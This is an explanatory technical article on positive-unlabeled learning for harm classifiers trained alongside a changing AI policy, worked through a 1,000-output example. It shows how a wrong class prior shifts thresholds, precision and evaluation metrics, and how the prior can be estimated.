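# Wrong base rates in positive-unlabeled harm classifiers trained alongside a changing policy

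## What is a positive-unlabeled harm classifier, and why does it need a base rate?

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's reply or a robot's movement, is to be harmful. Developers use these scores to block outputs, to choose cases for human review and sometimes to train the AI system itself. They usually build a classifier from labeled examples of both harmful and safe outputs. In positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, only one class has labeled examples. That class is called positive even when its members are harmful outputs. The remaining examples are unlabeled and include both classes in an unknown proportion.

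PU methods make up for the missing labels with one number that somebody has to supply, the share of positives in the pool. Statisticians call it the class prior or base rate and write it π. If the classifier's scores also train the system that fills the pool, π changes during training, so a value that was right at the start may be badly wrong by the end.

### Unreviewed is not the same as safe

Suppose a team that runs a language model has confirmed a few dozen harmful outputs, and its logs hold many more outputs that nobody has read. Harm can be very rare in such logs. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At a rate of 0.017%, a reviewer would have to read nearly 6,000 prompts, on average,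 to find one. Rates vary a lot with the source of the data. In the test set of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 3.56% of the 6,998 prompt–response pairs (about 249) are harmful.

An item can lack a label because it is negative, or because it is positive and nobody picked it out. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, give the example of diabetes, which often goes undiagnosed, so a patient record without the diagnosis does not show that the patient is healthy. They call treating every unlabeled item as negative the most naive of the available assumptions. *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* (2017), which searches customer reviews for reports of dangerous products, makes this assumption in its baseline. It labels the whole unlabeled pool safe and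 trains as usual, on the ground that such reports are rare and few of the labels will be wrong.

How much damage the shortcut does depends on the numbers. Suppose a language model has produced 1,000 outputs. Sixty are overtly harmful. Another 200 are ambiguous, of which 40 are harmful and 160 are safe, and the classifier has no features that distinguish the two. The remaining 740 are plainly safe. In total, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, so π = 0.1. The team does not know π, but it has a separate set of 20 confirmed harmful outputs. Twelve are overt and 8 are ambiguous, the same 60/40 split as among the harmful outputs in the pool.

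Suppose we label the whole pool safe and train a classifier. Overt outputs appear 12 times with a harmful label and 60 times with a safe one, so a classifier that fits its labels well gives an overt output a one-in-six chance of being harmful. With a cutoff of one half, it flags nothing. The product-review baseline weights the two classes so that each has the same total weight, which here makes each harmful label count as much as 50 safe ones. Overt outputs then score 91% and ambiguous ones 67%, so the classifier flags both groups, with 160 false alarms. Both versions rank the three groups correctly, but they place the line between harmful and safe differently, and the labels don't determine where it should be.

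### Terms, and an assumption about the labels

The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a source of outputs. Write p₊ for the distribution of positives, p₋ for that of negatives and p for the whole pool. Then

p = πp₊ + (1−π)p₋.

In the example, p₊ assigns probability 0.6 to overt outputs and 0.4 to ambiguous ones, while p assigns 0.06 to overt outputs, 0.2 to ambiguous ones and 0.74 to plainly safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an output x is positive is πp₊(x)/p(x). *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (Nakajima and Sugiyama, 2021) uses this form for its own method. The team has samples from both p₊ and p, so it can estimate the ratio p₊/p without more labels. The ratio is 10 for overt outputs, 2 for ambiguous ones and 0 for plainly safe ones. Multiplying by π = 0.1 gives the true chances of harm, which are 100%, 20% and 0%. Without π, the team could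 use the ratio to rank outputs by their chance of harm but could not calculate that chance.

This only works if the labelled positives resemble the positives in the pool. The standard version of this condition is *selected completely at random* (SCAR), which means that every positive has the same probability c of being labelled, whatever its features. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) gives a statistical test of an equivalent condition, that labelled positives have the same feature distribution as all positives.

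The example's 60/40 split makes it satisfy SCAR, but real review queues may not. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues drew part of their queue at random, part from items that the current model scored above a threshold, and part from items it was most unsure about. This strategy captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples when the category was rare, but a set of confirmed harms from such a queue probably leans towards harms that the earlier model already recognised. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) relaxes the condition so that the chance of a label may depend on an item's features. One must then either know how it depends on them, as a hospital might from its testing protocol, or add assumptions that allow one to learn it.

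A smaller problem is that removing labelled items from the pool lowers its base rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, point out that if reviewers label a fraction c of the positives and take them out, the share of positives in the pool falls from π to (1−c)π/(1−cπ). If reviewers found and removed half of the 100 harmful outputs in the example, 50 would remain among 950 outputs, and the share would fall from 10% to 5.3%. In their benchmark, methods that expect a sample of positives and an independent sample of the untouched pool did significantly worse when the pool was depleted in this way and nobody adjusted for it.

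### Which class carries the labels

In the *harm-labelled* setting the positives are harmful outputs, as in the example. *SafeMIL* (2025) is a case from imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying recorded behaviour. It starts with a limited number of trajectories (sequences of actions) marked as non-preferred and a larger unlabeled set. It learns a cost function by comparing groups of trajectories drawn from each, assuming that the non-preferred group has the higher average cost. It then copies only the unlabeled behaviour with a low estimated cost.

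Other work starts with good demonstrations, so its labelled positives are safe or successful behaviour instead of harmful behaviour. This is the *safe-labelled* setting. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats every state an expert visited as safe and the states the current policy visits as the unlabeled pool.

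*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the safe-labelled setting to language-model agents, which act through external tools. A safety monitor raises alarms on some of the agents' runs. The labelled positives are verified-safe runs that set off no alarm, the pool is the runs that did, and the aim is to find the false alarms. Across four combinations of dataset and monitor, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were false, so π was roughly 1,000 to 3,400 times the rates in OpenAI's prompts. SCAR fails almost by definition here, because the monitor accepted the labelled runs and rejected the hidden positives. Much of the method is meant to correct for this.

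The pool of 1,000 outputs has π = 0.1 in the harm-labelled setting and π = 0.9 in the safe-labelled setting. If training succeeds, the policy produces less harm, so π falls towards zero in the harm-labelled setting and rises towards one in the safe-labelled setting. A theorem about large π may therefore be useful for a safe-labelled classifier late in training but of little use for a harm-labelled one.

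### The PU risk

A classifier g gives each output a score g(x). Let ℓ(g(x), +1) be the loss, or penalty, for that score if the output is positive, and ℓ(g(x), −1) the loss if it is negative. Write E₊, E₋ and Eₚ for averages over positives, negatives and the pool. The ordinary risk, meaning the expected loss, is

R(g) = π E₊[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + (1−π) E₋[ℓ(g(x), −1)].

The second term needs labelled negatives, and there are none. But the mixture equation rearranges to (1−π)p₋ = p − πp₊, and the same subtraction holds for averages:

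(1−π) E₋[ℓ(g(x), −1)] = Eₚ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − π E₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)].

In words, first charge the classifier for every positive score it gives in the pool, as if the whole pool were negative. Then refund the part of the charge that falls on hidden positives, using the labelled positives to work out how large it is. Substituting this into the first line gives the PU risk:

R(g) = π E₊[ℓ(g(x), +1)] − π E₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)] + Eₚ[ℓ(g(x), −1)].

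The team can now compute every average from its data. The prior appears twice, both times as a weight on the labelled positives, and it sets the size of the correction.

The rewriting goes back to du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*. For a loss that simply counts mistakes, they reduce it to 2π times the share of positives missed, plus the share of the pool flagged, minus π. Four possible rules for the example can be checked by hand:

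| Rule | Positives missed | Pool flagged | PU risk | True errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100% | 0% | 0.20 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 100 missed |
| Flag overt | 40% | 6% | 0.08 + 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.04 | 40 missed |
| Flag overt and ambiguous | 0% | 26% | 0 + 0.26 − 0.10 = 0.16 | 160 false alarms |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0 + 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 900 false alarms |

The PU risk matches the true error rate in every row, even though no safe output is labeled. The best rule is to flag the overt outputs and let the ambiguous ones through, since four in five of the ambiguous ones are safe. This assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A team more worried about misses would give them more weight.

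### Why the estimate can fall below zero

The match in the table holds for exact averages. Suppose instead that a team has 20 labelled outputs and a neural network that can memorise them. The network learns to flag those 20 and to call every output in the pool safe, so the first term and the pool term are both 0. The subtracted term still has its full value of 0.1, which makes the estimated risk −0.1. If the network also flags nothing among fresh outputs, its true error rate is 0.1.

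With a loss that has no upper limit, such as the logistic loss, the estimate can fall without bound, because the subtracted term grows as the network becomes more confident about the 20 memorised outputs.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed this on images of handwritten digits, with even digits as positives. They used 100 labelled positives, 59,900 unlabeled images and a small network that still had far more parameters than labels. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero, while the risk on test data fell and then rose. A linear model on the same data did not have this problem.

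Their remedy starts from the observation that two of the three terms, taken together, estimate the loss on negatives, which cannot truly be less than zero. The non-negative correction (nnPU) puts a floor under that part:

R̃(g) = π Ê₊[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + max{0, Êₚ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − π Ê₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)]},

where the hats mark averages over the data at hand. In the example the floor lifts the memorising network from −0.1 to 0. That is still below the 0.04 of the best rule in the table, so the floor by itself would not steer training to the right classifier. The training procedure adds a second element. It works through the data in small batches, and whenever the floored part drops below a set tolerance in some batch, it takes a step in the reverse direction, which pushes the quantity back up and undoes some of the memorising.

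The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average. Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided the classifier is fixed, the loss is bounded, and the true loss on negatives is above zero. In the digit experiment, the corrected method finished with the lowest test risk, ahead of both the uncorrected version and an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 labelled negatives. Results were similar for larger networks on four benchmark datasets. But those benchmarks had base rates between 0.40 and 0.50, far from the rates at which harm appears in logs. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) mentions other stabilisers, based on absolute values, and proposes a smoother replacement for the floor.

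### Why training cannot find the base rate by itself

Kiryo and colleagues assume throughout their theory that π is known. In practice, a team puts an assumed prior π̂ into the loss. Nakajima and Sugiyama explain why the team can't choose π̂ by picking the value with the lowest loss. If π̂ = 0, both terms with labelled positives vanish, leaving only the penalty for positive scores in the pool. A classifier that calls everything negative minimizes that penalty.

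In the example, if we keep the floor and simply count mistakes, this useless pair has a loss of 0, while the right classifier with the right prior has a loss of 0.04. The rule that flags both overt and ambiguous outputs also has a loss of 0 for any assumed prior of 0.26 or more, because the subtracted term then cancels the entire penalty. We can therefore use the loss to compare classifiers at a fixed π̂, but not to choose between values of π̂.

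A validation set does not solve this problem if it also lacks labelled negatives. The accuracy measure that Wang and colleagues recommend for such data contains π. They also recommend a ranking measure that treats the unlabeled items as noisy negatives and does not need π. But it cannot determine whether to flag only the overt outputs or the ambiguous ones too, because both rules come from the same ranking. They also note that many published PU methods were tuned on validation data with labelled negatives, which a team with only PU data would not have.

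So π has to come from somewhere else. Bekker and Davis suggest using domain knowledge or labelling a small random sample. This is good advice for common harms, but at a rate of 0.017%, a random sample of 10,000 items would contain fewer than two positives on average. Estimating π from the positives and the pool instead requires a further assumption, such as irreducibility (that the negative distribution does not contain the positive one as a component). Du Plessis and colleagues showed that a wrong π produces a classifier suited to an "effective" prior that is neither the true nor the assumed one.

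### The training loop

When the classifier helps to train the policy, the pool is no longer fixed. The policy produces a batch of outputs, which go into the pool, often through a replay buffer (a store of outputs from recent versions of the policy). The classifier trains on the labelled positives and the pool. Its score then becomes a reward or a penalty, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its reward. The adjusted policy produces the next batch, with a different mix of outputs, and the cycle repeats.

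Language models already train in loops like this, though their classifiers have a different job. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy alongside a classifier that separates human-written answers, labelled 1, from the policy's own, labelled 0. An answer that passes an automatic check gets a reward equal to the classifier's probability that a human wrote it, and an answer that fails gets zero. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly trains a classifier to score a teacher model's responses above the student's, and uses that score as the student's reward. Training the student and classifier together beforehand was crucial to the final result.

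In these systems the label 0 is correct by definition, because the policy wrote the answer. If the classifier is meant to recognise safety or success, the same label is the old shortcut of treating the unlabeled pool as negative, and it becomes less accurate as the policy improves. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) uses the PU risk in the training loop for this reason.

The PU risk removes the false labels, but π still has to be chosen for each round. Suppose one round of training in the example halves both overt and ambiguous harm and changes nothing else about what harmful and safe outputs look like. The next 1,000 outputs contain 30 overt and 20 ambiguous harmful outputs, so the true prior is 0.05, but the prior in the loss is still 0.1 unless somebody changes it.

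## What does a wrong base rate do to the classifier?

A classifier misses harmful outputs when the assumed prior π̂ is too low and flags harmless ones when it is too high. In a training loop, the gap between π̂ and the true prior π can change every round, but its effect is easier to see in a fixed pool. Suppose the pool stays as it was at the start of the example, with 100 harmful outputs among 1,000 (π = 0.1), and only π̂ changes.

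### The effective prior

For a loss that counts mistakes, the PU risk with an assumed prior is

R̂(g) = 2π̂ · m + (share of the pool flagged) − π̂,

where m is the share of positives that the classifier misses. The flagged part of the pool contains hidden positives as well as false alarms. If a is the share of negatives flagged, its size is π(1−m) + (1−π)a. Substituting this gives

R̂(g) = (2π̂−π) · m + (1−π) · a + (π−π̂).

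The last bracket is a constant and has no effect on training. With the right prior, the other two terms have the weights π and 1−π, as in the ordinary risk. With a wrong prior, the weight on misses shifts by twice the error and the weight on false alarms doesn't move. Du Plessis and colleagues rescale the two weights so that they sum to one, and call the first of them the effective class prior:

π̃ = (2π̂−π) / (2π̂−2π+1).

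Training with π̂ produces the classifier that is best for a pool where the share of positives is π̃. In the example, π̂ = 0.3 gives π̃ ≈ 0.36, which is further than π̂ from the true share of 0.1.

If the assumed base rate π̂ is half the true rate π or less, the weight on misses is zero or negative and learning fails. This happens because flagging every hidden positive adds π to the pool penalty and subtracts 2π̂ from the terms with labelled positives, so it lowers the loss only if 2π̂ > π.

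The same accounting works for a single output. Flagging x adds p(x) to the pool term and takes 2π̂p₊(x) off the rest, so the best classifier flags x when

2π̂p₊(x) > p(x).

The true chance of harm is πp₊(x)/p(x), so this rule flags x when that chance is above π/(2π̂). The cutoff is 50% when π̂ is correct, 25% when π̂ is twice the true value, and 100% when π̂ is half the true value. In the last case the classifier flags nothing, because the chance of harm can't exceed 100%.

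In the example, p₊/p is 10 for overt outputs and 2 for ambiguous ones, so the classifier flags overt outputs when π̂ is above 0.05 and ambiguous ones when it is above 0.25. At π̂ = 0.1 it flags the 60 overt outputs, all of them harmful. At 0.04 it flags nothing. At 0.3 it flags 260 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. Any π̂ between 0.05 and 0.25 gives the same decisions as the true prior, but only because no output in this pool has a true chance of harm between 20% and 100%. A real pool probably has outputs throughout that range, so even a small change in π̂ would change some decisions.

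### Why rare harm is the sensitive case

For small errors, the effective prior moves by about 2(1−π) times the error in π̂. An error of 0.01 moves it by 0.002 when π = 0.9 and by 0.018 when π = 0.1. Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that a rough estimate of the prior is enough when most of the pool is positive, but that the estimate needs to be accurate when the true prior is small.

The cutoff π/(2π̂) depends only on the ratio of the true prior to the estimated one, so the estimate's accuracy should be judged by its relative error. Markov and colleagues found a rate of 0.017% for hateful content with threats. At that rate, an estimate of 0.0085% or less would make the classifier flag nothing, while an estimate of 1% would make it flag anything with more than a 0.85% chance of being harmful. An estimator that is right to within one percentage point would therefore be useless for this pool,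 although it would be excellent for a balanced one.

Guarantees about the error rate don't help much when harm is rare. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) proves that, with a bounded loss, the extra risk from wrong priors grows at most linearly with the worst error in them. For two classes and a loss that counts mistakes, the estimated risk is off by (π̂−π)(2m−1), where π̂ is the assumed prior, π is the true prior, and m is the fraction of harmful outputs the classifier misses. This is never larger than the error in the prior, so the chosen classifier's error rate is at most 2|π̂−π| above the best possible. But at a harm rate of 0.017%, a classifier that labels every output harmless misses all the harmful ones and still has an error rate of only 0.017%.

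The safe-labelled setting tolerates larger errors in the estimated prior. There the same pool has π = 0.9, and the classifier accepts an output as safe when its true chance of being safe is above 0.9/(2π̂). That chance is 0% for overt outputs, 80% for ambiguous ones and 100% for the rest. The classifier makes the right decisions for any π̂ above 0.5625, so the team could underestimate the prior by more than a third without changing any decisions. Below that value the classifier stops accepting the ambiguous outputs, and at 0.45 or less it accepts nothing.

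This tolerance depends on the loss, since the algebra above holds for losses whose two penalties for a score always add up to one, such as the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss. Du Plessis and colleagues also tried the hinge loss, which breaks this condition, in the same formula with the correct prior. On pairs of handwritten digits with π = 0.9, its error rate was about 9.9% for every pair, which is the result of calling everything positive. In the safe-labelled setting, calling everything positive lets all the harm through. With the ramp loss, the error rate was between 1.4% and 8.9%.

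### What the non-negative correction changes

So far the risk has had no floor. With the non-negative correction, overestimates do more damage. Write r for recall, the share of positives that the classifier flags, and q for the share of the pool that it flags. When the loss counts mistakes, the corrected risk is

R̃(g) = π̂(1−r) + max{0, q − π̂r}.

As long as q is smaller than π̂r, the second term is zero and extra flags don't increase the loss. If some of those flags catch more positives, the first term falls, so the loss keeps falling until q = π̂r.

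When π̂ = 0.2, the best classifier without the floor flags only the 60 overt outputs. Then q is 0.06 and π̂r is 0.12, so the corrected risk allows more flags. If the classifier can split the ambiguous group using a feature unrelated to harm, flagging half of that group raises q to 0.16 and r to 0.8. At that point π̂r is also 0.16, so there is no room for more flags. The classifier now flags 160 outputs, of which 80 are harmful.

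The general result follows in one line. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is πr/q. If the floor stops the classifier at q = π̂r, then

precision = π/π̂.

Doubling the prior halves the precision, whatever the outputs look like. When the averages are exact, the floor has no effect on underestimates. The flagged share q includes the harmful outputs that the classifier catches, so it can't be smaller than πr. If π̂ is below π, q is therefore above π̂r.

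| Assumed prior | Effective prior | Flagged without the floor | Flagged with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | none (negative weight) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 60, all harmful | 60, all harmful |
| 0.11 | 0.12 | 60, all harmful | about 68, of which 62 harmful |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 60, all harmful | 160, of which 80 harmful |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 260, of which 100 harmful | 260 to 300, of which 100 harmful |

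The wide margin for overestimates, from 0.1 up to 0.25, is gone, and even an overestimate of a tenth now causes some false alarms. At π̂ = 0.3 the classifier catches every harmful output, and also flagging up to 40 plainly safe outputs does not change the loss.

In the safe-labelled setting, a classifier that calls everything safe has a corrected risk of exactly zero at π̂ = 1. The same identity does not rule this classifier out. Because π̂ cannot be more than 1, the identity guarantees that the precision of "safe" is at least 90%, but calling everything safe also gives 90% precision.

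These results assume exact averages and a classifier that can draw any boundary. A trained network may not reach the limit, though the reverse step in Kiryo and colleagues' procedure pushes it in that direction.

### Log loss can have no minimum

The loss in most classifiers is some version of log loss, and an overestimate affects it differently. Let s be the classifier's estimate of the chance that x is harmful. With log loss, the contribution of x to the uncorrected PU risk is

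−π̂p₊(x) · log s − (p(x) − π̂p₊(x)) · log(1−s).

If π̂p₊(x) is smaller than p(x), both weights are positive and the best score is s = π̂p₊(x)/p(x), which is the true chance of harm multiplied by π̂/π. At π̂ = 0.04, overt outputs score 40% and ambiguous ones 8%. Both are below 50%, so the classifier again flags nothing.

If π̂p₊(x) is larger than p(x), the second weight is negative. The loss then falls without limit as s approaches 1, so there is no best score. For overt outputs this happens at any π̂ above 0.1, because their true chance of harm is already 100% and the formula would give a score above that. The loss of the memorising network in the previous section also fell without limit, but because the sample was small. More data would not help here, because the averages are already exact. The floor stops the fall, but it applies to the pool as a whole and can't correct the scores of one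 group.

### Threshold damage and ranking damage

A wrong base rate can misplace the threshold between harmful and safe outputs, and it can also make the classifier rank outputs in the wrong order. A team that blocks every output above a fixed score needs both the threshold and the ranking to be right, but a team that always reviews the 100 highest-scoring outputs needs only the ranking.

When a classifier is trained with log loss and too low a base rate, every score shrinks by the same factor. The outputs keep their order, even when π̂ is below π/2 and nothing gets flagged. The team could therefore restore the right decisions by lowering the cutoff, if it knew by how much. When the base rate is too high, the scores of all outputs with π̂p₊ > p approach 1, and the order among the most suspicious outputs can be lost.

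A wrong base rate does more damage with the sigmoid loss, which Kiryo and colleagues used for nnPU. The contribution of x is then a constant plus s · (p(x) − 2π̂p₊(x)), which is linear in s, so the best score is either 0 or 1. Training rarely gets that far, so in practice the scores keep some of their order. But if π̂ is below π/2, the slope is positive for every output and training pushes all the scores towards zero.

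### Experiments with wrong priors

Du Plessis and colleagues confirmed in their reply to reviewers that their 2014 experiments used the true prior throughout, so those experiments did not test the effective prior. Three years later, Kiryo and colleagues ran a direct test by training nnPU on four benchmark datasets with π̂ set to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times the true value. They averaged the test error over ten random samples.

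On handwritten digits, larger errors in the prior led to worse results, and underestimates hurt more than overestimates. On the other three datasets, a moderate overestimate did as well as the true prior or better. The best value was 1.1 times the true prior on two of them and 1.2 times on the third, CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Some of this asymmetry follows from the formula. With a true prior of 0.49, as in the digit data, a 20% underestimate lowers the effective prior by 0.12 and a 20% overestimate raises it by 0.08. But this doesn't explain why an overestimate would beat the true prior. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a larger π̂ makes the floor take effect more often, which protects the network from memorising its labelled examples. If so, the wrong prior helps because it offsets overfitting. None of the tested priors came near the π/2 limit on these fairly balanced datasets.

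*Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*, by Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), includes a test with rarer positives. They set the true prior to 0.2 on eight datasets and trained nnPU once with that value and once with a prior estimated from the data. They measured only the ranking, using the average recall over all cutoffs that wrongly flag at most 20% of negatives. A random ranking scores 0.1 on this measure. The table is sorted by estimated prior.

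| Dataset | Estimated prior (true value 0.2) | nnPU score, true prior | nnPU score, estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| IJCNN | 0.113 | 0.543 | 0.198 |
| CODRNA | 0.159 | 0.791 | 0.639 |
| EPSILON | 0.159 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| FMNIST | 0.208 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| MNIST | 0.214 | 0.677 | 0.676 |
| SUSY | 0.226 | 0.474 | 0.488 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.382 | 0.116 | 0.494 |

Underestimating the prior did not improve the ranking in any of the four cases, and overestimating it caused no noticeable harm in the other four. Most of the changes are small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence for this pattern comes mainly from IJCNN, CODRNA and CIFAR10. On IJCNN the estimate was 57% of the true value, just above the failure limit, and the ranking lost most of its value. This fits the account of the sigmoid loss above, though the experiment was not designed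 to test it. On CIFAR10 nnPU barely beat chance with the true prior and became useful with a prior almost twice as large, so a correct prior does not guarantee a good classifier.

Other methods depended on the prior much less. Kumagai and colleagues' method trains directly for this ranking measure and uses π to locate the relevant cutoffs. Replacing the true priors with the estimated ones changed its scores by at most 0.017. An older method that maximises the ordinary ranking measure needs no prior. It beat nnPU in all 16 combinations of dataset and base rate (0.1 or 0.2), even though nnPU had the true prior. So a team that needs only a ranking may do best to leave π out of the training loss.

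Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, tested a wider range of errors, from a quarter of the true prior to four times its value. They used 14 datasets in which between 1% and 14% of examples were positive, and kept labels on a quarter of the positives. Their method combines the floor with a variant of log loss that gives more weight to hard examples. Ranking quality was best with the correct prior and fell most with large underestimates, but stayed fairly good over the whole range. This can be consistent with the π/2 limit, even though a quarter of the true prior is well below it, because they measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. With a loss like log loss, the ranking can stay good even when the threshold fails.

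Some evidence also comes from generative models. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one, to reports that sometimes leave out a finding. With a simulated omission rate of 20%, the model detected fluid around the lungs best when the assumed prior was 0.6, which was too high. It caught 81% of cases, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86. With a prior of 0.4, which was too low, these figures fell to 69% and 0.79, close to those of ordinary DPO. The model handled 93% to 96% of healthy cases correctly throughout.

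For classifiers trained on two unlabeled pools with different base rates, *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* reports that accuracy and F1 on handwritten digits stayed fairly stable when the assumed prior was 10% to 30% too high. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) found that when a method needs one prior for training and another for deployment, errors in the two priors compound if they go in opposite directions.

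Based on these experiments, guessing high seems reasonable for ranking and for fairly balanced pools. But most of the tests either measure only the ranking or use data where positives are common. Kumagai and colleagues, for instance, tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives. None of the experiments measures what share of alarms is real at a fixed cutoff when harm is rare, which is where the identity π/π̂ predicts the largest share of false alarms. A team that assumes a base rate of 1% when the true rate is 0.1% could get nine false alarms for every real one.

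### Why evaluation can miss the error

One would hope to notice a precision of 50% before deployment. With only PU data this is harder than it sounds. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, work out which performance measures a team can recover from positives and a pool. Recall needs no prior, because the team can count how many held-out labelled positives the classifier flags. Precision and the false positive rate (the share of negatives flagged) both need it:

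precision = πr/q,

false positive rate = (q − πr)/(1−π).

Suppose the team trains with the floor at π̂ = 0.2 and evaluates with the same value. The classifier flags 160 outputs and has a recall of 0.8. The formulas give a precision of 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.16 = 100% and a false positive rate of zero, but the true figures are 50% and 8.9%. The estimated precision is 100% whenever the floor stops the classifier, because it stops it at q = π̂r and the precision estimate is π̂r / q.

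Without the floor, the same mistake would be easier to spot. The classifier would flag only the 60 overt outputs, with a recall of 0.6, and its estimated precision would be 200%, an impossible value that suggests π̂ is too high. Underestimates are even easier to detect, because a classifier that flags nothing has zero recall, and recall doesn't depend on π̂.

A wrong prior also distorts the choice of cutoff. Kumagai and colleagues show that the estimated false positive rate is off by (π−π̂)/(1−π̂) times the difference between recall and the true false positive rate, so the error is larger when the classifier separates the classes better. In the example, the rule that flags both overt and ambiguous outputs has a true false positive rate of 17.8%, but with π̂ = 0.2 the estimate is 7.5%, so a team with a 10% limit would approve the rule.

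The most common ranking measure is the AUC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. If we treat the pool as negative, we get a lower value, AUCₚᵤ, because some of the supposed negatives are positives. Jain and colleagues give the correction:

AUC = (AUCₚᵤ − π/2)/(1−π).

The right ranking in the example has an AUCₚᵤ of 0.918. Correcting this with the true prior gives 0.964, while using π̂ = 0.2 gives 1.02, which is again impossible. Jain and colleagues capped such values at 1 in their experiments, which is sensible for reporting but hides a sign that the prior may be wrong.

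In tests on 12 datasets, the correction usually helped, even with an estimated prior. On a concrete-strength dataset with π = 0.42, the uncorrected AUC was off by 0.255 on average, and correcting with an estimated prior reduced the error to between 0.060 and 0.068. But on a banking dataset with π = 0.095, the uncorrected AUC was off by only 0.042, and correcting with an estimated prior raised the error to between 0.088 and 0.115. The true AUC there was 0.884, so an error of 0.115 is almost as large as the gap between the true AUC and a perfect score. With the true prior, the error would have been 0.007.

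The correction is unnecessary for comparing two classifiers. Wang and colleagues recommend AUCₚᵤ as the ranking measure and prove that the classifier with the higher expected AUCₚᵤ also has the higher true AUC.

The easiest way to check the threshold is to read some of the flagged outputs, where harm is much more common than in a random sample of the whole pool. In the example with π̂ = 0.2, a reviewer who read 20 of the 160 flagged outputs would find about 10 safe ones, even though the estimated precision is 100%. The precision formula can also be solved for π. A measured precision of 0.5, a flagged share of 0.16 and a recall of 0.8 give π = 0.5 × 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.1, the true base rate. With 20 labels this estimate would be rough, and it depends on SCAR because the recall comes from the labelled positives. The check only works if the classifier flags something, so a team whose π̂ is below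 π/2 would first have to lower the cutoff.

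## How can the base rate be estimated from positive and unlabeled data?

A team that reads some of the flagged outputs can estimate the base rate π from what it finds. The estimators in this section instead use only the labelled positives and the unlabelled pool. Comparing these two datasets can rule out base rates that are too high but not ones that are too low, so every estimator needs an extra assumption about the negatives.

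### Many base rates fit the same data

In the example, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, 60 of them overt and 40 ambiguous. Suppose the base rate were 0.05 instead. Then 50 outputs would be harmful, and under SCAR they would have the same 60/40 split as the labelled ones, so 30 would be overt and 20 ambiguous. The other 30 overt outputs would be safe, along with 180 ambiguous ones. The team can't rule this out from the data, because it has no labelled safe outputs to show that safe outputs are never overt.

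The same move works for any pool. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, point out that for any γ between 0 and π,

p = (π−γ)p₊ + (1−π+γ)p₋′, where p₋′ = (γp₊ + (1−π)p₋) / (1−π+γ).

The new negative distribution p₋′ is the old one with some positives mixed in. It is a valid distribution, so more data would not help to choose between π and π−γ.

A base rate that is too high conflicts with the data. If it were 0.2, the pool would contain 200 harmful outputs, 120 of them overt, but it contains only 60 overt outputs. The overt outputs limit the base rate to at most 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. The ambiguous outputs limit it only to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the largest base rate that fits both groups is 0.1.

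Write P(S) for the share of the pool that falls in a set S, and P₊(S) for the share of positives that does. The positives in S can't outnumber the outputs in S, so π is at most P(S)/P₊(S) for every S. The lowest of these limits is the *maximum mixture proportion*:

π_max = min over S of P(S)/P₊(S).

This is also one divided by the largest value of p₊/p, which is 10 in the example. To see when π_max equals the true base rate, split P(S) into its positive and negative parts:

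P(S)/P₊(S) = π + (1−π) · P₋(S)/P₊(S).

The two are equal if the last ratio can be made zero or arbitrarily close to it. This is another form of the irreducibility assumption. It holds in the example because no safe output is overt. It also holds in the safe-labelled setting, where no harmful output is plainly safe. Plainly safe outputs make up 74% of the pool and 82.2% of the safe outputs, so dividing 0.74 by 0.822 gives 0.9, the true share of safe outputs.

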